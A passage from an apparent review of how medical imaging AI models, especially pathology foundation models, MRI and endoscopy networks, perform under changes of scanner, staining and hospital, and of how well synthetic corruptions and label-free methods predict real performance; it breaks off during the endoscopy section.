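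A shift can align with a model's weights by accident if the training data link the scanner to the diagnosis. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of images, and 80% of the first hospital's images show cancer, compared with 20% of the second's. A model could be right 80% of the time by identifying only the hospital. Training therefore rewards the model for giving weight to the colours and textures that differ between the hospitals. If a third hospital's scanner produced colours similar to the first's, the model would diagnose cancer too often there.

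### The same slides on several scanners

In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues isolated the effect of the scanner by scanning the same 384 breast cancer slides on five scanners from three manufacturers, including two units of the same Hamamatsu model. The slides came from a hospital in Stockholm, one per patient.

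The team tested 14 models, 13 of them pathology foundation models and one a ResNet trained on everyday photographs. Each model turned the slides into numerical features, and a small classifier used these to predict the tumour's grade or the status of one of three biomarkers (ER, PR and HER2). The team trained ten versions of each classifier on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection from other hospitals, so Stockholm was a held-out site.

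Discrimination, measured by AUC, was similar across scanners for most models and tasks. The exception was tumour grading, where most models did consistently worse on one scanner, a Grundium with a maximum magnification of 20× instead of 40×.

Calibration was much less stable. For most pairs of scanners, the predicted probabilities for the same slides differed systematically, so a fixed threshold would have a different sensitivity and specificity on each scanner. The two Hamamatsu units gave nearly identical probabilities, which suggests that the differences came from the type of scanner and not just from scanning a slide twice. The pattern resembles the fixed shift in the linear example, because the scores changed but the patients stayed in largely the same order.

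The displaced scores changed classifications. The team measured how well classifications agreed across the five scanners, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on ER. CONCHv1.5 and its predecessor CONCH, which also learned from image captions, were among the most consistent models but not among the best at the prediction tasks, so clean accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to consistency across scanners.

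Consistency between scanners can also be misleading. The ResNet's features changed the least by one measure, but this was because they were similar for all slides, even those from different patients. It also classified HER2 quite consistently despite a low AUC. Only 8.8% of the patients were HER2-positive, so a model can be consistent on most slides by nearly always predicting "negative".

Thiringer and colleagues did not test the models on synthetic corruptions. Adding those tests would be a good way to check the third premise, because the study already isolates the real changes.

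### Colour, sharpness and magnification

Scanner differences can be hard to see in ordinary test data. For *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 slides on five scanners and cut out ten matching regions per slide. When they plotted the colours and features of all the images together, the scanners overlapped heavily. When they compared each image with the same region on a reference scanner, most scanners separated clearly. Differences between tissues had hidden the smaller but consistent differences between scanners. A hospital that checks a new scanner by comparing the average colours of its images with those of other patients' slides could miss the shift for the same reason.

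Ryu and colleagues also trained networks to outline cancer and the surrounding tissue, using slides from only two of the five scanners. They then measured how much each network's outlines of the same region overlapped between each pair of scanners. They trained all the networks with random blur and noise, and some with changes in colour or style as well.

| Training changes | Average overlap (Dice) | Worst pair of scanners |
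|---|---|---|
| Blur and noise | 0.849 | 0.756 |
| Also random brightness, contrast and colour | 0.868 | 0.787 |
| Also simulated differences in staining | 0.885 | 0.819 |

Simulated differences in staining helped most in this comparison, especially for the worst pair. Every network was trained with blur and noise, so this comparison cannot be used to measure their effect. But networks trained with them clearly still had room to improve, and adding changes closer to the differences between real scanners achieved some of that improvement. Accuracy on the original task rose only from 0.800 to 0.806 with simulated staining, so testing on clean images would have revealed little of the gain.

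Carloni and colleagues compared a change of scanner with a loss of detail. They scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners at 40× magnification, and again on one of those scanners at 20×. They used features from five foundation models to predict mutations in EGFR, a gene that helps determine treatment. For each of 224 test specimens, the team divided the standard deviation of the model's outputs by their average size.

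| Model | Variation across six scanners | Variation between two magnifications |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 | 0.158 |
| UNI | 0.401 | 0.116 |
| Virchow | 0.443 | 0.125 |
| GigaPath | 0.450 | 0.174 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.324 | 0.117 |

Changing the scanner had 2.5 to 3.5 times as much effect as changing the magnification. Part of the gap arises because six readings usually spread more widely than two, but with normally distributed outputs that would explain a factor of only about 1.5. The measure is also unstable for specimens whose average output is close to zero, which is where the model is least certain. Even so, the results suggest that a corruption test based on lower resolution would miss much of what changes between scanners.

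The ranking of the models also depends on whether the magnification or the scanner changes. UNI varied least between magnifications but was third of five across scanners. However, the differences among the top models are small, and with only five models, the two rankings could easily differ by chance.

### Hospital signatures in pathology

Images from a new hospital usually differ in more than the scanner used. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PathoROB, a benchmark that measures how strongly pathology models respond to the hospital a slide comes from. The study covers 20 foundation models, 28 types of tissue or disease and 34 medical centres, and was published in Nature Communications in June 2026.

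All 20 models carried a hospital signature. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, a simple classifier could identify the hospital from a model's features with 88–98% accuracy. This doesn't necessarily cause errors, because a diagnostic classifier could ignore the features that reveal the hospital. The benchmark therefore also measures whether the hospital or the biology has more influence on which images a model treats as similar. For each image, it looks at the most similar images and computes a robustness index:

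RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of similar images from other hospitals with the same diagnosis, and OS is the number from the same hospital with a different diagnosis. If SO is 80 and OS is 20, the index is 0.8. An index of 0.5 means diagnosis and hospital influence similarity equally, and 1 means a shared hospital never outweighs a difference in diagnosis. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, reports indices between 0.463 and 0.877 for the 20 models.

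The signature caused errors in some experiments. In one, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue. An earlier study of ten models, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), also traced errors in classifying cancer types to images of other cancer types from the same hospital.

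An ordinary corruption benchmark can miss this problem. If software blurs the test images from every hospital, the colours that distinguish each hospital may remain, and a model may still use them as a shortcut to the diagnosis. The model would then look robust, but the shortcut would fail at a hospital where the same colours went with a different diagnosis. A strong colour corruption might expose the shortcut, but averaging scores across corruption types could hide the result.

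PathoROB does not isolate the scanner, because its hospitals also differ in how they cut and stain tissue and in which patients they treat. A fine-tuning experiment gives some idea of how much of the difference between hospitals comes from scanning and staining. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) fine-tuned seven foundation models on PLISM, a dataset with 46 types of human tissue, 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. The training aimed to make each model give similar features to the same spot of tissue under different stains and scanners. The models' robustness indices ranged from 0.47 to 0.86 before this training and from 0.84 to 0.91 after it.

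The training used no information about the hospitals in PathoROB, so stains and scanners probably account for a substantial part of the signature. The gain is somewhat overstated, because the team used the robustness index to decide when to stop training. But the gain was as large as 0.37, for Phikon-v2, so this choice is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Separating the scanner from the laboratory

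Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, designed a study to separate these causes, using slides of 14 kinds of soft tissue tumour and similar-looking conditions. To vary only the scanner, they scanned slides from one London laboratory on three devices. To vary staining as well, they sent adjacent sections of one case per diagnosis to 30 hospital laboratories and scanned the stained slides on the same three devices. They also assembled a more realistic test set of other patients' slides, which came from 74 institutions and were scanned on one make of scanner.

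On this last set, all seven models did worse than on slides from the London laboratory that supplied the training data. Average accuracy across the 14 diagnoses fell from 93.9% to 84.2% for the foundation model UNI-v2, and from 82.1% to 46.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Since both sets came from the same make of scanner, the losses must come mainly from differences in staining, other laboratory work and patients. Adding 121 slides from other institutions to the training data significantly improved four of the seven models. A test that imitated only scanner differences would therefore have missed a large part of the drop in accuracy.

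In *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, Akebli and Della Mea (2026) held out hospitals and scanners in separate experiments. They tested ten foundation models on two tasks by training a small classifier on each model's features. For distinguishing colorectal tumours from benign tissue, AUC changed by no more than one percentage point. The results differed for sorting breast tissue into four classes. The table shows how much performance fell compared with tests that mixed all the sources.

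| Measure, breast tissue | Held-out hospital | Held-out scanner |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 1.6 to 3.8 points | 1.7 to 3.7 points |
| Accuracy | 3.6 to 8.8 points | 5.6 to 10.9 points |
| F1 score | 6.9 to 14.0 points | 13.6 to 19.5 points |

The F1 score, averaged here over the four classes, combines missed cases and false alarms. As in the Stockholm study, AUC fell less than the measures that depend on actual classifications. The models also tended to mistake non-invasive tissue for invasive cancer. The best model, Virchow2, did so for 2.8% of non-invasive patches in the mixed test, 8.2% at held-out hospitals and 14.1% on held-out scanners. For Phikon-v2, the figures were 3.9%, 24.4% and 30.4%. These errors matter because the distinction affects staging and treatment.

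Akebli and Della Mea conclude that a new scanner was harder for the models than a new hospital, but the evidence is weaker than the F1 scores suggest. One of the seven scanners had no patches of invasive cancer. If the software counted this class as zero for that scanner, a typical F1 score of 0.85 would fall by about 12 points when averaged over all seven. The F1 score for invasive cancer fell 10 to 14 points more on held-out scanners than on held-out hospitals, so this artefact could explain most or all of the difference. Accuracy, which does not have this problem, fell only about two points more on held-out scanners. The scanners also came with different patients and hospitals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either the scanner or the hospital.

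### Scanner makers in MRI, CT and X-ray

Radiology has less evidence from repeated scans, partly because a second CT or X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation. Guo and colleagues instead split each of seven public datasets by scanner manufacturer. They trained one network on each group, tested it on both groups, and repeated the process ten times. They report that AUC fell in 11 of 14 comparisons, but their results table lists only 13, ten of which show a fall. The average change in AUC was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and −0.02 for CT.

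The two manufacturers' scanners imaged different patients, so a network could do worse on the other group simply because those patients were harder to diagnose. Averaging the two networks' losses in performance largely removes this problem, because a harder group makes one network's loss look larger and the other's smaller by about the same amount.

| Dataset | Average change in AUC over both directions |
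|---|---|
| Prostate MRI | −0.16 |
| Breast MRI | −0.03 |
| Chest X-ray | −0.07 |
| Lung nodule CT | −0.04 |
| Head and neck CT | −0.02 |
| Throat cancer CT | +0.01 |

The table leaves out kidney CT, for which the paper lists only one direction, with a change of −0.06. Five of the six datasets still show a loss, so a change of manufacturer seems to matter. The ordering of the three types of imaging is less certain. The MRI average depends heavily on one network, which was trained on prostate images from Siemens scanners and fell from 0.791 to 0.505, close to guessing, on other makes. Without that network, the MRI average is −0.034, not far from the CT average. The paper's appendix also reverses the prostate results, describing the Siemens-trained network as the one that generalised well.

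Guo and colleagues suggest that CT is more stable than MRI because manufacturers have standardised its settings more. This is plausible, and the echo-time example shows how MRI settings can change the contrast between tissues. But a large loss on one dataset is not enough to establish how much CT and MRI differ in stability.

They also tested whether adding Gaussian noise to the training images would help networks cope with another manufacturer's scanners. It didn't help at any of ten strengths on any of three datasets. If scanners differed mainly in their noise, this would probably have helped at least a little. However, they rescaled every image to a standard deviation of 1, and the weakest noise had the same standard deviation. If they added the noise after rescaling, even the weakest noise was as strong as all the contrast in the image, and gentler noise might have worked better.

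### Which designs isolate the scanner

| Study | Same tissue on each scanner? | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Thiringer and colleagues | Yes, the same slides | Nothing |
| Ryu and colleagues | Yes, the same regions | Nothing |
| Carloni and colleagues | Yes, the same specimens | Nothing in the six-scanner comparison |
| PLISM dataset | Yes, for each stain | Nothing between scanners; stain and adjacent sections in the stain comparison |
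| Chai and colleagues | Yes, in the two controlled experiments | Staining in one of them; staining and patients in the 74-institution test |
| Akebli and Della Mea | No | Patients, laboratories and often hospitals |
| Guo and colleagues | No | Patients, scanner settings and sometimes hospitals |
| Kömen and colleagues | No | Patients, cutting and staining |

Designs that mix several causes are closer to what happens when a hospital adopts a model, but they do not always rank the same models highest as designs that isolate the scanner. Virchow2 was the most robust model in the tests by Akebli and Della Mea. It also had the highest robustness index of the seven models that were later fine-tuned. But in the Stockholm study, its features were among those that changed most when only the scanner changed. Phikon-v2 did badly in all three comparisons.

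The fine-tuning study reports two scores for each of its seven original models. They are the robustness index across hospitals and how often the model matches a patch of tissue to the same spot on another scanner, choosing from 256 patches. The rank correlation between the two scores is −0.29. With only seven models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.86 to 0.60, so the true relationship could be moderately positive. But if the two rankings really are this different, no corruption score could predict both well, because a score that ranked these models perfectly for a new scanner would have a correlation of −0.29 with their robustness across hospitals.

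## Simulations and estimates fitted to real devices and sites

Generic blur and noise imitate a new scanner poorly, so some researchers start from measurements of real equipment. They calculate how a scanner setting changes an image, or recolour slides to match stains measured in a laboratory. This should make the third premise, that simulated changes resemble real ones, easier to satisfy. But even if a simulated image closely matches a real one, a model may do well on one and badly on the other, because it can depend on details that the comparison didn't cover. Testing whether simulated images predict failure therefore requires comparing the model's errors on both kinds of image, which takes labelled images from the real device or site.

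### Calculating a changed MRI protocol

Posselt, Avci and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation of acquisition shifts in T2 weighted fluid-attenuated inversion recovery magnetic resonance*, used the physics of MRI to calculate how a brain scan would change if a hospital chose different settings. They worked with FLAIR, a type of scan that suppresses the signal from the fluid in and around the brain so that the lesions of multiple sclerosis stand out. The signal from a tissue is approximately

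s = ρ × [1 − 2e^(−TI/T1) + e^(−(TR − TE_last)/T1)] × e^(−TE/T2)

Three of these quantities are properties of the tissue. ρ is its density of hydrogen nuclei, T1 measures how slowly its magnetisation recovers after a radio pulse, and T2 measures how slowly its signal fades. The rest are timings set on the scanner. The scanner inverts the magnetisation with a pulse, waits for a set inversion time (TI), excites the tissue and records the signal after the echo time (TE). TR is the time until the cycle repeats, and TE_last is the time of the last echo in a cycle.

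The part in square brackets accounts for the fluid suppression. Fluid's magnetisation recovers so slowly that it is still passing through zero when brain tissue already gives a strong signal. With the T1 that Posselt and colleagues estimated for fluid (4,376 milliseconds), it reaches zero at an inversion time of about 2,480 milliseconds. The last factor is the echo-time effect described in the previous section. Lesion signal fades more slowly than white matter signal, so a longer echo time makes lesions easier to see.

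The equation describes pure tissue, and a real scan also contains mixed pixels, noise and artefacts. The team therefore started from real scans. For each pixel, they estimated how much of it each tissue filled. They then searched for tissue properties that reproduced the contrast in the real scan, calculated the image that these properties would give, and subtracted it from the real one. The remainder became a texture map. To simulate a new protocol, they recalculated the tissue signals with a different TE and TI and put the texture back:

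simulated pixel = κ × (Σ PV_t × s_t + texture)

PV_t is the share of the pixel that tissue t fills, and κ is the scanner's brightness scale. The change is structured because the same equation applies to every patient, and it does not move the anatomy or the lesions.

To check the images, the team scanned ten healthy volunteers on one scanner with five protocols. They used the middle protocol (TE 112, TI 2,500) to simulate the other four, which combine the extreme values of TE and TI. The table shows how far the average simulated signal was from the real one.

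| Echo time / inversion time (ms) | White matter | Grey matter | Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 / 2,900 | 18% | 7% | 75% |
| 150 / 2,200 | 19% | 9% | 36% |
| 84 / 2,900 | 13% | 8% | 22% |
| 84 / 2,200 | 12% | 8% | 58% |

The percentages for fluid are large partly because its real signal is close to zero. The white matter errors are more important, because a network has to find the lesions against that background. These errors seem to come mainly from T2. The fitting procedure gave white matter an average T2 of 69 milliseconds, whereas the volunteers' real scans at two echo times implied 94. With the lower value, the calculated signal would be about 14% too weak at the long echo time and 11% too strong at the short one, which accounts for most of the error in the table.

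Posselt and colleagues then simulated 49 versions of the scans of 20 patients with multiple sclerosis, combining seven echo times with seven inversion times. They ran two lesion-outlining networks on all of them and fitted a curved surface to each network's average F1 score:

F1 = a + b·TE + c·TI + d·TE² + e·TI² + f·TE·TI

The surfaces fitted very well, with an R² of 0.991 for one network and 0.982 for the other. F1 fell most at short echo times, where lesions hardly differ from white matter. A manufacturer could use such a surface to predict which settings keep F1 above an acceptable minimum, which is the kind of threshold prediction hospitals need.

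But the team did not compare the surfaces with the networks' performance on real scans taken at other settings. The volunteers were healthy, so their scans had no lesions to detect. At the patients' original settings, F1 on simulated and real scans agreed to about three decimal places, but the method almost guarantees this, since the texture map contains whatever the calculation missed. A high R² shows only that simulated performance varies smoothly with the settings, and it would be just as high if the simulation's errors also varied smoothly.

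The error in T2 could make the surface wrong in this way. If the fitting also underestimated T2 in the patients' white matter, the simulated background was too bright at short echo times. Unless the lesions were too bright by a similar amount, they would have stood out less than in a real scan, and the simulation would exaggerate the loss of performance.

Posselt and colleagues also conclude that echo time affects the networks more than inversion time, because the coefficients for echo time are larger. This is physically plausible, but the coefficients are per millisecond. Inversion time varies by 700 milliseconds across the protocols in the table, and echo time by only 66. A coefficient for echo time would therefore have to be about ten times as large to have the same effect.

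The study therefore supports the claim that the simulated brain tissue is realistic to within about 20% when settings change on one scanner. Posselt and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted F1 values are uncertain. Scanning a group of patients twice on the same day, with a different protocol each time, would test the prediction directly. MRI involves no ionizing radiation, so the main burden would be the scanner time.

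### Recolouring slides to match measured stains

Staining also follows a simple physical law. Most pathology slides carry two dyes. Haematoxylin colours cell nuclei purple, and eosin colours most other tissue pink. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) separated the two dyes in digital slides and changed them to match stains from real laboratory protocols.

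Brightness is awkward to work with because each layer of dye absorbs a share of the light that reaches it, so the effects of two layers multiply. The Beer-Lambert law converts brightness into optical density, which simply adds up:

OD = −log(I / I₀)

I is the brightness of a pixel in one colour channel, and I₀ is the brightness where there is no tissue, usually 255. With natural logarithms, a pixel with a brightness of 94 has an optical density of 1. Twice as much dye gives an optical density of 2 and a brightness of about 35. Across the red, green and blue channels, each pixel is then approximately a sum of the two dyes and a remainder:

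OD ≈ i_H·s_H + i_E·s_E + i_R·s_R

Here s_H and s_E are the colours of haematoxylin and eosin, i_H and i_E are their amounts, and the last term is what the two dyes do not account for. To imitate another laboratory, the software rescales the amounts or swaps the colours, then converts the result back to brightness.

The new values came from PLISM, the dataset of repeatedly stained and scanned tissue also used in the fine-tuning study above. Schoenpflug and colleagues measured the dyes in all 91 combinations of stain and scanner. They excluded two staining protocols as unrealistically intense and chose four conditions from the rest: a pale stain, a dark stain, one with similar dye colours and one with distinct dye colours. These measurements include the scanner's effect on colour, so the conditions do not differ only in staining. In PLISM, the difference in colour between the two dyes varied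 more between scanners than between staining protocols.

The team then tested 306 models that use slides of colorectal cancer to detect microsatellite instability, a genetic feature that helps doctors choose a treatment. They had trained 300 of the models on a public American collection, with 100 variants for each of three pathology foundation models, and took the other six from earlier publications. The test slides came from 738 patients in SurGen, a collection the team used only for testing.

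The original SurGen slides provide some evidence that the simulated stains are realistic. The amount of haematoxylin ranged from 0.57 to 3.10 across the slides, compared with 0.68 in the pale condition and 3.22 in the dark one. The dyes' colours differed more in some real slides than in the most distinct simulated condition. The simulation is less realistic in giving every slide the same target amount or colour, because slides from a real laboratory that stains darkly would still vary.

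### What the staining range was compared with

Schoenpflug and colleagues scored each model's robustness as the difference between its highest and lowest AUC across five conditions (the original staining and the four simulated ones), so a smaller difference means a more robust model. These differences ranged from 0.007 to 0.079, while AUC on the original slides ranged from 0.769 to 0.911, so the choice of model affected AUC more than the simulated staining did.

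The correlation between this range and AUC is −0.22 in the paper's abstract and −0.28 in the results section, which uses AUC on the original slides. Models with a higher AUC tended to have a slightly smaller range, so they were slightly more robust. At a correlation of −0.28, the model with the smaller range would also have the higher AUC in about 59% of random pairs.

| Foundation model | Correlation between range and AUC | 95% interval |
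|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | −0.51 | −0.63 to −0.39 |
| Virchow2 | −0.36 | −0.52 to −0.19 |
| H-Optimus-1 | −0.14 | −0.36 to 0.10 |

The team calculated the intervals from random resamples of the patients, so the intervals reflect chance in patient selection but not how much the correlation might change with other foundation models. The three models in the table already differ considerably.

Although SurGen is an external collection, these correlations don't show that simulated staining predicts performance at a new site, because the team calculated the range from the SurGen slides and their labels. A hospital with such labels could measure AUC directly instead of predicting it. A useful test would be to calculate each model's range on slides from the training collection and check whether it predicts AUC on SurGen better than ordinary validation AUC does. All 300 trained models are public, so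 other researchers could run this test without training any.

Schoenpflug and colleagues did not compare the range with real performance at laboratories that stain differently. In their simulations, models built on Virchow2 were less robust to staining changes than those built on UNI2-h or H-Optimus-1, but in the tests by Akebli and Della Mea, Virchow2 was the most robust model at held-out hospitals and on held-out scanners. A good result for simulated staining may therefore not carry over to hospitals. The tasks were different, and real hospitals differ in more than staining, so this indirect comparison doesn't show that the simulation is wrong.

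The range could still help separate models that are equally accurate. Ten models had an AUC above 0.90 and a range below 0.03. Their AUCs were nearly identical (0.902 to 0.911), but the seven built on UNI2-h had ranges of 0.009 to 0.013, compared with 0.020 to 0.024 for the other three. The first premise requires this kind of difference, though these results show it only for simulated changes.

The study also measured only AUC. Classifications at a fixed threshold could change even when AUC hardly does, as in the Stockholm scanner study, so a small range in AUC is not enough to show that a model is safe to use. Schoenpflug and colleagues suggest measuring changes in calibration next.

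### Learning to predict accuracy from altered datasets

For both simulations, someone must choose in advance which settings or stains to imitate. If a hospital can supply some of its own images, even unlabeled ones, a developer can use them to estimate how large the change is. Deng and Zheng proposed one way to do this in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020).

A developer alters a labelled set of images in many ways, making each version a separate dataset. The labels remain known, so the developer can measure the classifier's accuracy aᵢ on each version. They also summarise each version as a list of numbers fᵢ, such as the average of the features that the network extracts from its images, and fit a regression to predict aᵢ from fᵢ. For a new site, they calculate f from the unlabelled images and use the regression to predict the classifier's accuracy.

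As an invented example, suppose a model's accuracy is estimated from a single feature. The feature averages 1 in a slightly altered dataset, where accuracy is 90%, and 3 in a strongly altered one, where accuracy is 78%. If it averages 2 at a new hospital, a straight line through these two points predicts 84% accuracy there.

This method is more flexible than averaging synthetic corruptions into a score, which gives every hospital the same prediction. It uses the hospital's images to determine which altered datasets count most. No single alteration has to match the new scanner, as long as the altered datasets cover a wide enough range around it.

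The regression can fail because two datasets with similar features can have different accuracies. In the example, the hospital's average might be 2 because its scanner blurs images or because its patients have more advanced disease. The regression predicts 84% in both cases, although it was fitted only to the effect of image alterations on accuracy. It is also unreliable when the new site's features lie outside the range of the altered datasets, though a developer could at least detect that without labels.

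Deng and Zheng tested the prediction itself and report promising results on real datasets. *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* (2021) keeps the same training procedure but uses a richer summary of the features, which could help distinguish datasets whose features have the same average. For medical imaging, the method would need testing on several held-out hospitals, because the regression might work well for a new scanner but poorly for a different mix of patients.

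### Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) also uses a new site's unlabelled images. Its tool, MOVAL, relies on the model's confidence and needs no altered images or regression. In the simplest case, confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and its confidence is reliable, about 90 of them should be right, so average confidence is an estimate of accuracy.

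Neural networks are usually overconfident, so their confidence needs correcting first. A common method divides the network's raw scores by a number T, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. Raw scores of 2 and 0 for two classes give a confidence of 88% when T is 1 and 73% when T is 2. The developer chooses T so that average confidence equals accuracy on labelled validation images from the training site, and applies the same T at the new site. If the corrected confidence averages 80% on the validation images and 70% on the new hospital's images, the estimated accuracy at the new hospital is 70%.

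MOVAL adds a separate confidence correction for each predicted class, because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. It also averages three estimates, each based on a different way of defining or correcting confidence. The same approach can estimate other measures, such as sensitivity or F1.

Li and colleagues report results for 6,572 test settings, but these cover only 449 distinct shifts, because each shift is counted again for every measure, training method and amount of calibration data. Of the 449, 421 are synthetic, including 190 on small everyday photographs, and only 28 are real medical datasets from other scanners or institutions. The table gives the average absolute error of MOVAL's estimates in percentage points, with the number of shifts in brackets.

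| Task | Measure | Synthetic shifts | Real shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the prostate, MRI | F1 | 1.7 (83) | 1.6 (5) |
| Outlining the heart, MRI | F1 | 4.3 (65) | 2.6 (4) |
| Outlining stroke lesions, MRI | F1 | 2.1 (83) | 25.5 (12) |
| Classifying skin lesions | Accuracy | none | 3.9 (7) |

MOVAL's estimates for the prostate and the heart were at least as good on real data as on altered scans. For stroke lesions, the error was about 12 times as large on 12 held-out scanners as on altered scans. The results on synthetic shifts alone would have suggested that the heart was the most difficult of the three MRI tasks, and would have given no reason to expect a large error for stroke lesions. That error is also hard to see in the paper's headline figure for 3D segmentation, 7.7 points, which averages the 25.5-point error for stroke lesions with three errors of about 2 points.

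The same gap appeared when Li and colleagues varied the amount of calibration data. As they increased the number of labelled stroke scans from one to nine, the error on altered scans fell from 13.5 points to 0.5, while the error on the real scanners stayed between 25 and 29 points. Nine scans looked sufficient on the synthetic test, even though more scans from the training site could not fix the error on the real scanners.

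Some of the gap may come from how the team built the tests. They made the altered stroke scans from the same validation data they used for calibration, while the scans from the 12 other scanners came from new patients. Differences between the two groups of patients may also have contributed. But the prostate and heart tests also compared altered scans with data from new patients, and they showed no such gap.

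### Why confidence can miss a failure

A likely explanation is that the network missed lesions without any sign of doubt. MOVAL estimates sensitivity as

Σ(lesion probability in the outlined voxels) / Σ(lesion probability in all voxels)

where voxels are the small cubes that make up a 3D scan. Suppose a network outlines 1,000 voxels with an average lesion probability of 0.9, and gives each of the 1,000 voxels in a second lesion a probability of only 0.01. The estimated sensitivity is 900 / (900 + 10), or 99%. If 900 of the outlined voxels really are lesion, the true sensitivity is 900 / 1,900, or 47%.

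Calibration can account for the usual number of missed lesions at the training site by lowering the network's confidence in the voxels it outlines. It cannot account for additional misses on a new scanner if the network is as confident as before. The errors for stroke lesions fit this explanation. On the real scanners, estimated sensitivity was wrong by 29.3 points on average, but estimated precision, the share of outlined voxels that are lesion, was wrong by only 7.9.

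On the skin data, MOVAL estimated overall accuracy at the seven other institutions with an average error of 3.9 points, compared with 20.8 points for uncorrected confidence. But its estimates of sensitivity, averaged across lesion types, were off by 23.0 points. Harmless moles make up much of the data, and 99% of one collection, so an estimate of overall accuracy can be good even when the estimates for rarer and more dangerous lesions are poor.

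Synthetic shifts were more useful for comparing methods of estimating a diagnostic model's performance. For stroke lesions, the version of the method with the smallest error on altered scans, 1.8 points, also had the smallest error on the real scanners, 16.8 points. The altered scans therefore identified the best method but greatly understated its error.

Li and colleagues say that MOVAL's estimates are most reliable when the new site has similar patients, labels cases the same way and has a similar share of each disease. Even then, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate without some assumption about how confidence relates to correctness at the new site. They recommend labelling a small local sample when the shift may be severe or when confidence measures disagree.

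For a task like outlining brain lesions, that sample does not need to be large. In the multiple sclerosis scans that Posselt and colleagues used, the standard deviation of F1 between patients was 0.15 for one network and 0.22 for the other. If local scans vary similarly, someone could estimate average F1 to within about 7 to 10 points by outlining the lesions in 20 of them by hand, which is accurate enough to detect an error of 25 points.

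## Simulated and real loss of image quality in endoscopy

A research group at Amsterdam University Medical Centers and Eindhoven University of Technology has tested similar improvements to its software on images with simulated damage and on real images of poor quality. The software looks for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which long-term acid reflux changes the lining of the lower oesophagus. The condition raises the risk of cancer, so patients have regular check-ups with an endoscope, a flexible tube with a camera. Doctors can easily miss early neoplasia (early cancer or the abnormal tissue that precedes it). They must rinse away mucus, inflate the oesophagus and hold the camera steady to get a clear view, so image quality depends heavily on the doctor.

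### Damage within clinical limits

Jaspers, Boers and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness evaluation of deep neural networks for endoscopic image analysis*, applied synthetic corruptions to four endoscopic datasets, two public and two of their own. They calibrated the severities to clinical practice. According to the documentation of their software, TUE-ARIA's *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Automated Cancer Detection in Endoscopy*, severity 2 matches the degradation expected in images taken by experts. Images are still realistic at severity 5, the highest level in the published test. The software can go up to severity 10 for extreme cases.

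This scale is more useful to a hospital than one based on numerical similarity between images, such as the one Cui and colleagues used, because its limits have a clinical meaning. But calibration only sets the strength of simulated blur, and it cannot add defects that the software cannot simulate.

Within these limits, performance fell by 11.6%, but by only 7.7% when the team used newer network designs and pretrained them on GastroNet-5M, a collection of about 4.8 million endoscopic images from eight Dutch hospitals. In pretraining, a network learns general visual features, usually from everyday photographs, before it learns a medical task.

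The same improvements also gave the best results on 342 real images of lower quality, so a developer who chose a design by its results on simulated damage would have chosen well for these images. But this agreement doesn't show that the simulation ranks the other designs correctly, or that performance on real images also falls by about 8%.

Jaspers and colleagues add that peak performance and robustness did not always go together. This supports the first premise, that a corruption score measures something beyond clean accuracy. A later study by the same group, *Representation-driven Endoscopic Visual Embedding Alignment for Latent Generation* (Caetano, Jaspers and colleagues, 2026), supports this premise less. The study compared eight pretrained networks by training a simple classifier on each network's features. It tested the classifiers on 273 images of Barrett's oesophagus and 819 damaged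 copies, each with one to five kinds of damage at once, at severities from 1 to 5.

| Network | Pretraining images | AUC, clean | AUC, damaged | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | GastroNet-5M | 0.835 | 0.814 | 2.1 |
| DINOv2 | GastroNet-5M | 0.818 | 0.810 | 0.8 |
| REVEAL | GastroNet-5M | 0.786 | 0.754 | 3.2 |
| DINOv2 | General | 0.772 | 0.724 | 4.8 |
| DINOv3 | General | 0.765 | 0.744 | 2.1 |
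| Endo-FM | Other endoscopic | 0.764 | 0.692 | 7.2 |
| EndoViT | Other endoscopic | 0.629 | 0.524 | 10.5 |
| SAM2 | General | 0.583 | 0.524 | 5.9 |

Across the eight networks, AUC on clean images and AUC on damaged images had a correlation of 0.98. The networks ranked almost identically on the two tests, so testing on damaged images gave a developer very little new information. Pretraining on GastroNet-5M reduced the drop in AUC for DINOv2 but not for DINOv3. EndoViT, also pretrained on endoscopic images, had the largest drop, so endoscopic pretraining does not guarantee robustness even to simulated damage.

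### Good and poor frames from the same patients

Jong, Jaspers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Implementing Endoscopic Artificial Intelligence*, built a test from real videos of 117 patients who were not in the training data, 61 of whom had neoplasia. For each patient, a researcher picked a high-, a moderate- and a low-quality frame of the same part of the oesophagus, and an expert confirmed the choice. The frames differed in blur, lighting, how clean the lining was and how far the oesophagus had expanded. The patients and diagnoses were the same at each quality level, as in the studies that scanned the same slides on several scanners.

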